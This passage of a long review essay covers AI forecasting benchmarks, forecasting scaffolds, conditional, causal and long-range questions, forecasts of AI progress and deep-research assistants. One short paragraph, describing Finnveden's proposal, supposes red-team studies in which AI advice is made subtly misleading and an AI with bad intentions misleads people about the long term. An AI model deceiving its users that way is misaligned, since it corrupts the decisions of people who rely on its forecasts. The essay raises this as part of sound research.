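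Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to leave out the correction because other people had singled out both beforehand. This reason is less convincing for Cassi than for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison from the start, because the institute singled out Cassi for already leading on many of the same questions.

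None of this means that people forecast better than AI again. The superforecasters could see the market prices too, and their lead over the market is about as uncertain as Cassi's. It matters more for the redundancy objection that much of a good market score comes from information a crowd has already put together. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it, barely better than always saying 50%. They had no news either, so a system that can search would presumably do much better. Still, a ministry that wants to know whether another government will break an agreement may find that there is no market price for that question.

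The Financial Times ran a related test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI system matched the market and, by its own written reasoning, relied heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters beat both. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. But the Fed makes only about eight of these decisions a year, so the test provides only limited evidence.

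### Questions that suit a machine

AI systems can look up long runs of data and calculate base rates faster than people can, which helps them on dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute says AI matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, two months before the wider result. By July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in provisional scores. The institute regards market questions as a better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

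In FutureEval's spring results, the bot team beat the professionals by an average of 3.47 points on questions with a numerical answer, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple choice. This pattern would fit the idea that machines do best with data, but it comes from only 27 numerical and 9 multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus warns against reading much into it. Preseen's bot also beat every human in a Metaculus finance contest. Astral Codex Ten's best guess in July was that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else.

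De Neufville doubts that the line between data and judgement is so firm. People often use judgement because the full analysis would take too long, and an AI system can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's documents. For another, it checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. If this kind of research helps with many political questions, AI systems have an advantage on much more than share prices and temperatures. It would still help little where the relevant facts aren't written down.

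### Is human performance close to the limit?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, they explain that some of the error in any forecast comes from chance in the events themselves, and they think good human forecasters have already removed most of the rest. In chess, by contrast, people's limitations left computers much more room to improve on human play.

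The prediction has held up so far. In both 2026 seasons of FutureEval, the bots roughly matched a team of professionals but did not surpass it. But a system at a permanent ceiling would at first get the same near-zero scores against professionals as one about to pass the human level, so two seasons aren't enough to distinguish them. Neither FutureEval nor ForecastBench has reported a separate result for geopolitics.

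Kapoor and Narayanan use elections as their example, and human forecasters predicted them well in November. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market. (One race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would lead whoever won it.) The superforecasters were more confident than the market in several Democrats who won, so the 16 results are not really independent. The comparison doesn't show how an AI system would have done, but it suggests that a system that only matches the market on elections can still improve.

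The test will get harder to interpret over time. Top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so they may improve along with the bots. The head-to-head score could then stay near zero for years while forecasts on both sides got better. That would match the wording of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, which allows for people with tools, but it wouldn't show that people had been near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

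The redundancy objection may not depend much on whether forecasting accuracy has a ceiling near the human level. If it does, AI systems have nearly reached it on ordinary short-range questions, and a specialised tool can add little accuracy. If it doesn't, general models should keep forecasting more accurately as they improve. AI is also far cheaper, even when it is only as accurate as human forecasters. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. FutureSearch's system answered a question about the common cold in five minutes for $8. However, that question was about 2040, and none of these contests shows how good the answer was.

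## How much does a purpose-built forecasting system add to the model inside it?

A good forecasting scaffold seems to be worth about six to twelve months of progress in general models. Most of the AI systems that have caught up with top human forecasters use one, so scaffolds probably helped AI catch up sooner. But they take few resources to build, so it is less clear that anyone needs to build them deliberately.

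### Inside one scaffold

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater that works in four steps:

1. Ten copies of a general model research the question separately. Each one chooses its own searches, reads the results and searches again before giving a probability.
2. The system averages the ten probabilities.
3. Another copy of the model, the supervisor, looks for points on which the ten disagree, such as how often similar events have happened. It runs more searches to settle them. If it reports high confidence in its new forecast, that forecast replaces the average.
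4. A formula moves the result further from 50%.

The team tested these steps on 498 past questions from ForecastBench, with OpenAI's o3 as the model:

| System | Brier score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| o3 off the shelf | 0.1221 | |
| One research run | 0.1182 | 0.0039 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Average plus supervisor | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |
| Full system | 0.1076 | 0.0049 |

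On the same questions, superforecasters scored 0.1110.

The formula in the last step corrects for the tendency of language models to hedge, which Alur and colleagues suspect comes from post-training. It multiplies the log odds of the forecast by √3:

ln(new / (1 − new)) = √3 × ln(old / (1 − old))

A one-line formula moves forecasts away from 50%, so 70% becomes 81%, 30% becomes 19%, and 50% stays the same. Raising a forecast from 70% to 81% improves the Brier score only if events forecast at 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. With o3, the formula produced a third of the total gain.

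The supervisor may add nothing, since Alur and colleagues report the same 0.1076 when they apply the formula to the plain average of the ten forecasts. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the system did slightly better without the supervisor (0.1242) than with it (0.1258). A supervisor that read the ten forecasts but couldn't search did worse than simple averaging because it gave too much weight to outliers.

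ForecastBench's best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the full system's gain of 0.0145 equals roughly 11 months of model progress. On the market questions the gain was only 0.0066, or about five months if models improve at the same pace there. The choice of model mattered more. Without the supervisor, replacing o3 with GPT-4o worsened the system's score on the market questions from 0.1242 to 0.1485, a difference about three times the gain o3 got from the same scaffold.

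Other leading systems use different methods. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe Cassi's system in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. After the searches on sub-questions, two models (o3 and GPT-5 at the time) make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and gives a final probability. If a market price exists and differs a lot from this probability, a model can revise the forecast. This step improved the score by nearly 0.01, but it can't help on questions without a market.

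xAI's entry was much simpler. It gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and the model's standard tools, then averaged eight forecasts. In January 2026 it was tied with Cassi's system, behind only the superforecasters. A company with a strong new model could evidently match an elaborate scaffold with a few lines of engineering.

### Where "nine months" comes from

Metaculus estimated the value of scaffolds from its Fall 2025 bot tournament. It compared the top five scaffolded bots with its own baseline bots, which combine five answers to the same short prompt. Metaculus found that the scaffolded bots did better by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question, while frontier models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. Dividing one by the other gives:

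- Low end: 5 / 0.9 = 5.6 months
- Midpoint: 8 / 0.9 = 8.9 months
- High end: 11 / 0.9 = 12.2 months

Metaculus's "9 months" matches the midpoint. A bot with an 8-point lead assigns a probability of about 54% to the actual outcome when the baseline assigns 50%. That difference is useful over hundreds of questions, but it would rarely change a single decision.

The estimate is probably a bit high for a good scaffold, because Metaculus picked the five bots after seeing their scores, and some of them will have been lucky. It is certainly too high for a typical scaffold. In spring 2026, only 17 of the 111 bots from outside Metaculus finished ahead of its best baseline bot, though some of the others did worse because they skipped questions. In a test described in *SocietyBench* (2026), three off-the-shelf, general-purpose agent frameworks all made the model Doubao's forecasts slightly worse. But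 someone who asks a chatbot once doesn't get the benefit of averaging five answers, so a good scaffold may have a larger lead over ordinary use than over the baseline.

*Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (FutureSearch, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. FutureSearch's agents forecast about 1,900 questions that had already resolved, using a frozen copy of the web from before the answers were known. The company's own system beat the best single-model agent in the test, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, by 0.010 (margin of error about 0.003). That lead would equal seven or eight months of progress at the pace seen on ForecastBench, although the scoring is slightly different. FutureSearch sells its forecaster and keeps the design secret, and it left out the newest models at maximum effort because they cost too much to run.

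One result from the same test supports the redundancy objection. GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better in its developer's agent kit than in FutureSearch's research scaffold, but at about four times the cost. Switching made no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort. So AI companies already supply some decent scaffolding with their models.

In November 2026, Alexander estimated a six-month lag, which is near the low end of Metaculus's range, but gave no calculation. If the lead were still 8 points, a six-month lag would mean that models were gaining 1.3 points a month. The estimate might be lower because models were improving faster or the lead had shrunk, or it may just be a rougher guess.

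### Why the simple bots fell behind

Metaculus's baseline bots have kept much the same prompt since 2024. Their best finishes look like this:

| Tournament | Best baseline bot |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 |
| Q4 2024 | 6th of 44 |
| Q1 2025 | 1st of 45 |
| Q2 2025 | 2nd of 96 |
| Fall 2025 | 14th of 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th of 173 |

After the first quarter of 2025, Wilson and Bash concluded that the model mattered most and that prompting and infrastructure added marginal gains. Metaculus said much the same after the second quarter, under the heading "Models matter more than prompts". By the Fall survey of 39 bot makers, Metaculus had changed its view, writing that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference when everyone uses a frontier model.

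These findings are compatible. In early 2025 most competitors avoided o1 and o3 because of the cost, so the baseline bots running them had better models than most of the field. By Fall, 34 of the 39 surveyed makers used a frontier model, and the remaining differences between bots came largely from their scaffolds. This shift could have happened even if scaffolds hadn't improved, though Metaculus thinks models have become better at using them.

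The spring result may overstate the scaffolds' contribution. Metaculus's bots kept the same models all season, and the best of them ran GPT-5.1. Nine of the ten best-placed makers who answered the spring survey used the newer GPT-5.4, so some of their lead may have come from the model. But a newer model didn't always help, since the baseline bot with GPT-5.2 scored no better than the one with GPT-5.1. The decline also seems to have stopped, since 14th of 134 and 18th of 173 are both just outside the top 10% of the field.

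Programming shows the opposite trend. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on software tasks for the same models in different scaffolds. Success rates ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. In the Opus comparison, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code came within a percentage point of the best. That comparison included fewer scaffolds, which may explain some of the narrowing. Still, if forecasting follows the same trend, elaborate scaffolds will soon add little.

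### What the winners did differently

Metaculus has surveyed bot makers to find out which parts of a scaffold help. In Fall 2025, prize winners made about 28 calls to a model per question, against 7 for the others, and drew on more research sources. The spring survey, which Metaculus published in *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, mostly failed to confirm the earlier patterns. The table gives correlations with tournament score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

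| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping very high and very low forecasts | 0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (winners only) | 0.02 |
| Hours spent on development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

After Metaculus corrected for the number of features tested, none of the 33 in the spring survey had a statistically significant link with score. Only 48 tournament entrants answered, and winners had to respond to collect their prizes, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect. So far, there is clearer evidence that good scaffolds help than there is about why they help.

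The formula correction that helped o3 so much may already be out of date, and may now do harm. Cassi doesn't use one because it finds that current models are already broadly well calibrated. In the spring survey, makers who pushed their forecasts towards 0% or 100% tended to score worse, though the correlation (−0.30) was not significant.

### If models improve twice as fast

If general models started gaining 1.8 points a month instead of 0.9, an 8-point lead would equal 4.4 months of progress instead of 8.9, and the full range would shrink to 2.8–6.1 months.

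This calculation holds the scaffolded system fixed while the models improve, but the system's builders can switch to each new model. If the scaffold still adds 8 points, the system stays 8 points ahead of the model alone. Cassi's system had broadly the same architecture in July 2026 as in January, and it was the top AI system on ForecastBench despite six months of progress in general models. A scaffold becomes redundant when it no longer improves the latest model's forecasts. That could take much longer than nine months, or it could happen within one or two model generations, as it did with the formula.

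Refitting takes work, however. FutureSearch's results show that a change that helps one model may do nothing for another, so builders need to test each combination. One pass over its benchmark takes hours and costs about $2,000, and a live tournament takes months to produce results. If AI progress were very fast, a team that relied on live tournaments would be testing models already out of date.

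### A lead that hobbyists can supply

The case for building scaffolds deliberately is that a government facing a crisis can't wait nine months for the next models. If its analysts have to judge hundreds of connected questions in a few weeks, a modest gain on each could add up.

But somebody else would probably build the scaffold anyway. In the Fall 2025 tournament, the makers of top-ten bots had spent anything from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work, and hours had almost no relationship with score. The winner in late 2024 took between 15 and 40 hours, according to a comment on *Metaculus Q4 AI benchmarking bots are closing the gap*. In the second quarter of 2025, three students or hobbyists finished ahead of every start-up, and the winner, Panshul, published the code, so anyone can copy it. Panshul's bot writes one report on how often similar events have happened and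 another on the details of the case, then makes five forecasts with three different models. A newcomer can also get Metaculus's template bot running in under an hour.

For a charity considering building another general-purpose forecasting bot, this evidence favours the redundancy objection. The bot might be nine months ahead of plain models, but the charity would only give people such a bot sooner by the time somebody else would have taken to offer one as good. For short-range public questions, that time may be close to zero.

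Some of this cheap supply of forecasting bots exists because people deliberately worked to create it. Metaculus runs the tournaments, offers the prizes and explains what works, and the Foresight Institute and Coefficient Giving funded its review of the evidence. Without this support, hobbyists would have had less reason to build bots and a harder time learning how.

Hobbyists also have less reason to do the upkeep. One leading bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a unit error, enough to cancel an average lead of 8 points per question over ten questions. *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* quotes another maker, who lost 90 points by not telling the bot to assume that the event hadn't happened yet. Such mistakes cost prize money in a tournament, but a ministry using the same bot would need someone to catch them before it acted on the forecast.

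## Do good forecasts of ordinary events mean good forecasts about AI and policy?

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask whether an event will happen within the next few months. A government considering an agreement on AI also needs to know what is likely to happen if it signs, how much of that would be due to signing, and what the situation will be in ten years. There is little evidence about how well such questions can be answered, and some of it is discouraging. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) found that language models' forecasting ability varies greatly with the subject of the question and how the researcher asks it. A good tournament score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model would answer the government's questions.

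### If one thing happens, how likely is another?

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander's example is how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The start-ups FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts, but nobody has shown how good those forecasts are. According to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a condition was.

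The experts Alexander spoke to expect AI to get better at answering conditional questions gradually as models get smarter. They think AI is still worse at this than top superforecasters, and they wouldn't guess how it compares with an average smart person. They are working on a benchmark that should give a better answer in a few months.

Testing conditional forecasts is slow because researchers can score them only if their conditions come true. If each condition has a 10% chance, they have to ask about 100 questions to get ten usable results. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) partly avoided this in their benchmark paper, *ForecastBench*, by asking models about pairs of events. For example, if a model gives a 20% chance of a US recession and a 2% chance of both a recession and a record high for the stock market, its forecasts imply a 10% chance (2/20) of a record high given a recession. However,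 the researchers didn't give these pairs to the human forecasters, whose time was too expensive, so there was no human score for comparison.

Part of the weakness may come from how models handle probabilities rather than from what they know about the world. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on explicit probability distributions and found that they consistently did worse on tasks involving conditional probabilities. The paper suggests that running code could help. AI agents now do this routinely, so general progress may fix this part of the problem without special effort.

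### When a correct forecast misleads about cause

A causal question asks what difference an action would make. A conditional forecast can be perfectly accurate and still give the wrong answer to it. Suppose a government wants to know whether an emergency AI law would prevent serious accidents. The table shows 1,000 equally likely futures, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Early warning signs? | Emergency law? | Futures | Futures with a serious accident |
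|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 160 | 48 (30%) |
| Yes | No | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| No | Yes | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| No | No | 720 | 72 (10%) |

The law lowers the risk of an accident both when there are warning signs and when there aren't. But governments mostly pass it when they are already in danger, so the chance of an accident is higher if the law passes (52/240, or about 22%) than if it doesn't (88/760, or about 12%). A minister who saw only these two forecasts might wrongly conclude that the law nearly doubles the risk.

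To find the law's effect, the forecaster has to keep the chance of warning signs at 20% in both cases:

- With the law: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%
- Without the law: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

The law therefore cuts the risk by more than a third.

The experts Alexander consulted suggest having AI do this with many more factors. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which are too many for people to work through but would only add to an AI system's computing bill. At least one company already tries something similar, though no studies have measured how well it works. The method should fail if the forecaster leaves out an important factor that affects both the law and the accidents. Many of the 1,024 combinations will also be so unusual that there is little evidence about them.

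History happens only once, so it is hard to check a causal forecast in the real world. The Forecasting Research Institute is working around this with Freeciv, a free game modelled on *Civilization* in which players build up rival countries. Researchers can reload a saved game and play it forward many times, with and without a single change.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which appears to come from this project, reports pilot tests of switching a country's government to a republic and of adding 500 to its treasury. In one pilot, Claude Opus 4.5 forecast much less accurately when told about the switch to a republic, but about as accurately as before when given a dummy condition that changed nothing. So the conditional wording alone didn't confuse the model, and it probably misjudged what the new government would do. This is a different problem from the one the institute seemed to find earlier.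 The pilot covers one change and a model from late 2025, and the paper warns that it isn't a finished benchmark.

Alexander sees no obvious reason why the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts should be different in the game Freeciv than in the real world, even though the real world is harder to predict. One possible reason is that a change of government in Freeciv works through fixed rules, while the effects of a real law depend partly on how people try to get around it.

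Policy analysts also ask what would have happened without a past decision. This is harder than predicting the effect of a change when all the facts are known. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to whatever the user enters, and the user entered 3 and got 10. To work out what 5 would have given, a model first has to infer that the hidden number is 7, then add it to 5 to get 12. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini were almost perfect on coding tasks when they were given the hidden value, but got less than half right when they had to infer it.

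The paper concludes that models need training aimed at this skill as well as general improvement. This is only weak evidence against the redundancy objection, because a computer can check the answers to these puzzles, so AI companies can easily train on them, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. The effects of real policies are harder to check. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on whether an outcome would have risen, fallen or stayed about the same if a country hadn't adopted a particular policy, and reports that their reasoning depends on how intuitive the case is. This is worrying in an adviser, since people need the most help when the answer is counterintuitive.

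### Forecasts more than a year ahead

ForecastBench does include long-range questions. In the original design, each question based on a dataset had eight deadlines, from seven days to ten years. But a ten-year forecast from July 2024, when the superforecasters took part, can't be scored until 2034. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* pointed out that only a fraction of the questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this point because it sells human forecasts, but the dates support it.

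Human crowds provide some reassuring evidence. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted. But the analysis found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, the ones governments care about most.

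In the Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Finnveden describes how future AI forecasters might learn at three horizons:

| Horizon | Available outcomes | How a system could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Short, such as tomorrow's news | Very many, with AI writing and resolving the questions | Training builds instincts that are hard to put into words |
| Medium, 1–12 months | Some | Researchers compare different ways of reasoning and teach models the best ones |
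| Long, over a year | None in time to be useful | People judge the reasoning |

Questions from past years can't fill the gap unless somebody trains a model only on old data, because current models' training data already includes the outcomes. Long-range outcomes also tend to share causes. A thousand questions about 2036 might all depend on how fast AI develops, and would then provide much less information than a thousand questions about independent events.

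Finnveden proposes studying which arguments help people make accurate medium-range forecasts, and applying those lessons to longer-range questions. People would have to be able to understand the lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. A 100,000-word prompt that happens to give good results would be no use, because nobody could tell whether it should still work for forecasts ten years ahead. In some of these studies, a team would try to make the AI's advice subtly misleading. If this misled people, Finnveden says we should assume that an AI with bad intentions could also mislead them about the long term.

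This seems like the best plan available, but some forecasting habits that work over six months will fail over ten years. For example, Metaculus's standard prompt for bots includes an instruction to consider what happens if nothing changes. That is good advice for questions about the next three months, because little usually changes in that time, but it is probably much worse for questions about the next decade.

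Another approach is to revise long-range forecasts as nearer-term questions resolve. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts built networks of such questions, whose answers would be informative about the risk from AI. But each link in such a network is a conditional forecast, so an AI system that is bad at conditional forecasting would struggle to build one.

### Forecasts of AI progress

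AI policy depends heavily on how fast AI improves, and forecasters have repeatedly expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had made some of the forecasts as a member of a panel of AI experts:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
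| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI can do with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
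| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Task length means how long a human expert would take, as measured by the research organisation METR. Todd's forecasts for the two tests were above the panel's average, so most people's forecasts were further from the actual results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says anyone who took what the leaders predicted within six months, and expected it to take 6 to 18 months instead, would have done pretty well.

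Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous math questions with a $1 million prize each. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a median 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September.

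The 5% forecast alone is weak evidence of a problem, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. The pattern of low forecasts is more worrying. In an earlier tournament covered in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by 6–11% a year, while the research group Epoch estimated 34–91%. Ajeya Cotra knew about this tendency and still underestimated AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described predicting in January that by the end of the year AI would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. By early March, the estimated task length had already risen from about 5 hours to 12. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours), but Cotra considered the January forecast much too conservative.

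Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is an anomaly. They have a decent case, because the errors are not independent, so twenty of them may amount to little more than one piece of bad luck. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and when the faster trend continued, these forecasts tended to be too low together.

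Some forecasters also overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found that projections based on METR's benchmark gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

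Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and revenue, but it is much less clear that they underestimated AI's effect on the world. If they made a systematic error, it may be easy to correct. Todd had overlooked that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. After correcting this and giving the faster trend more weight, Todd made better forecasts. Somebody could add both corrections to a prompt in an afternoon, and a new general model may learn them from articles like Todd's.

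But forecasters noticed these errors only because the results came in within two years. For longer-range questions, Finnveden's scheme relies on human feedback. Superforecasters would be an obvious choice to give it, but on AI progress they would have trained the models to make the same mistake they did.

### Should Alexander have believed the treaty forecast?

Astral Codex Ten recounts that in July 2026 Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centre activity. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander's allies in AI safety had recently put a great deal of money and energy into securing such a treaty. He rejected the forecasts, arguing that the question was unlike those AI forecasters have proved good at, and that AI experts have often predicted AI better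 than superforecasters have. He admitted that it looked bad to do this the first time a forecast challenged his worldview.

Alexander's first reason is sound, because no tournament has tested these systems on enough unprecedented treaties to tell a good 1% forecast from a bad one. Even with 100 such questions, a researcher would expect only one treaty if the true chance was 1% and five if it was 5%. The two systems' agreement adds little evidence, since both are probably built on similar general models and could share the same errors.

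The second reason is weaker, because whether two rival governments sign a treaty is mostly a political question. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with excellent records of forecasting AI capabilities have done much worse on politics and geopolitics. Nardo's example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical predictions held up, but most of its political and cultural ones did not.

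The known error about AI progress could still matter, since faster progress might frighten governments into a deal. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives the treaty a 5% chance if progress is very fast and 0.5% otherwise, and thinks very fast progress is 20% likely. The overall chance is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%. Raising the chance of very fast progress to 60% makes it 3.2%. In this example, correcting the error more than doubles the forecast but still leaves the treaty very unlikely. The question is also narrow, since a treaty that relied on human inspectors instead of cryptography would presumably count as a No.

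Distrust is more reasonable if people decide which kinds of forecast to distrust before they see the answers. Alexander also asked both systems whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and they gave 7% and 8.8%. That question was well outside the tested range too, but Alexander was comfortable with the answers, partly because a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. He could have asked the same person, or specialists in arms control, the treaty question. If they had said 10%, that would have been a much better reason to doubt the AI forecasts than his hope that they were wrong.

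The campaign for a treaty could be worth funding even if the chance of a treaty is 1%. That forecast presumably partly reflects the campaign, and even a small increase in the chance of a very valuable treaty could be worth a lot. Donors need to know how much their money changes that chance, a causal question that Alexander didn't ask.

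## Can general assistants already synthesise research reliably?

General assistants can now search the literature, read many papers and write a clear report with references. The reports are useful, but they leave out much of what an expert would include and often don't say how much the assistant checked. In the best direct comparison, from 2025, specialised tools still led by up to nine points out of 100, but one new general model had just closed more than half of the gap.

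### What a deep research mode does

A reviewer has to find the relevant trials and judge which to believe, as GiveWell does for bed nets, then combine their results, say how uncertain the answer is, and cite each source correctly. A review can reach the wrong answer even if it describes every trial it cites accurately. Suppose five of ten equally sized trials found that nets cut deaths by 20%, and the other five found no effect. A reviewer who finds only the first five will report a 20% cut instead of 10%.

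ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and other assistants offer a "deep research" mode for this kind of work. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, found that these modes increasingly share one design:

1. The assistant plans the research. Some products, such as Alibaba's, first clarify the scope of the question, as *TaxoBench* (2026) notes.
2. It searches and gets back titles, addresses and short extracts.
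3. It opens some of the pages and reads them.
4. It updates its plan and searches again until it decides that it has enough.
5. It writes a report with citations.

According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), the main difficulty is reconciling sources, more than finding rare facts. A good report has to match its sources, stay consistent across them and cover the whole question. The five steps don't guarantee any of this, because an assistant can still stop too early or cite a page after seeing only an extract.

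### The early lead of specialised tools

PaperQA2, from the research organisation FutureHouse, and OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are early specialised systems. Both search scientific papers and pass the relevant text to a language model.

infoDOCKET's *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval augmented language models* (2026) gives the main results of the OpenScholar paper, which *Nature* published in February 2026. The researchers built a benchmark, ScholarQABench, with 2,967 questions written by experts. On a task that required combining several papers, a small OpenScholar model beat GPT-4o in correctness by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5%. GPT-4o made up 78–90% of its citations, while OpenScholar cited about as accurately as human experts. Adding OpenScholar's search and self-checking to GPT-4o made its answers 12% more correct.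 In a separate comparison, 16 scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those of human experts 51% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026).

This was a strong case for building a specialised tool, but it was out of date by the time *Nature* published it. GPT-4o was then nearly two years old, and newer general models had already outperformed the small OpenScholar model.

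### Asta, Elicit and GPT-5 on the same questions

Ai2 tested 57 agents for *AstaBench* (2025), a set of scientific research tasks. In one task, agents write long answers to research questions and get marks for precision, coverage and correct citations:

| System | Type | Score | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA with o3 | Specialised | 88.7 | $2.93 |
| Asta Scholar QA with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Specialised | 87.7 | $0.13 |
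| Elicit | Specialised | 85.5 | Not reported |
| GPT-5 in a simple loop | General | 79.8 | $0.37 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | General | 79.4 | $1.80 |
| o3 in a simple loop | General | 66.4 | $0.28 |
| OpenScholar's small model | Specialised | 58.0 | Under $0.01 |

The simple loop lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools, with no steps designed for literature reviews. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 in this loop raised the score by 13.4 points and closed 60% of the gap to the best Asta system. GPT-5 didn't help Asta Scholar QA in the same way, and most of Ai2's other specialised agents did worse with it than with older models. *AstaBench* suggests that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for simple loops, in which case custom workflows could keep losing value.

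The specialised tools still had a real advantage, mainly because of better citations. Asta with a small Google model also beat GPT-5 at about a third of the cost. However, Ai2 built both the benchmark and the winning system. On a separate test of narrow questions that require a paper's full text, the GPT-5 loop scored 82.7% and FutureHouse's best agent scored 74.7%, though the margins of error overlap.

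### Better models or better search?

A test from July 2026 helps separate the model's contribution from the search tool's. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a tool that any AI agent can use to search Europe PMC, a large open database of life-science papers. A language model writes up to seven queries for each question, because papers use different names for the same thing (a paper on the gene TP53 may mention only its protein, p53). The tool runs the queries, ranks paragraphs from the papers it finds, and returns the relevant sentences with their sources.

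The developers scored answers by citation F1, which combines two measures. Recall (R) reflects whether every statement that needs a source has one that supports it, and precision (P) reflects whether each citation is relevant and necessary:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A report with 90% recall and 50% precision would score 64%. The results on ScholarQABench were:

| Model and search method | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
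|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with OpenScholar's search | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| PaperQA2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |
| OpenScholar's large model with its own search | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| GLM-5 with keyword search of OpenScholar's papers | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5 with Librarian | 73.8 | 79.4 |

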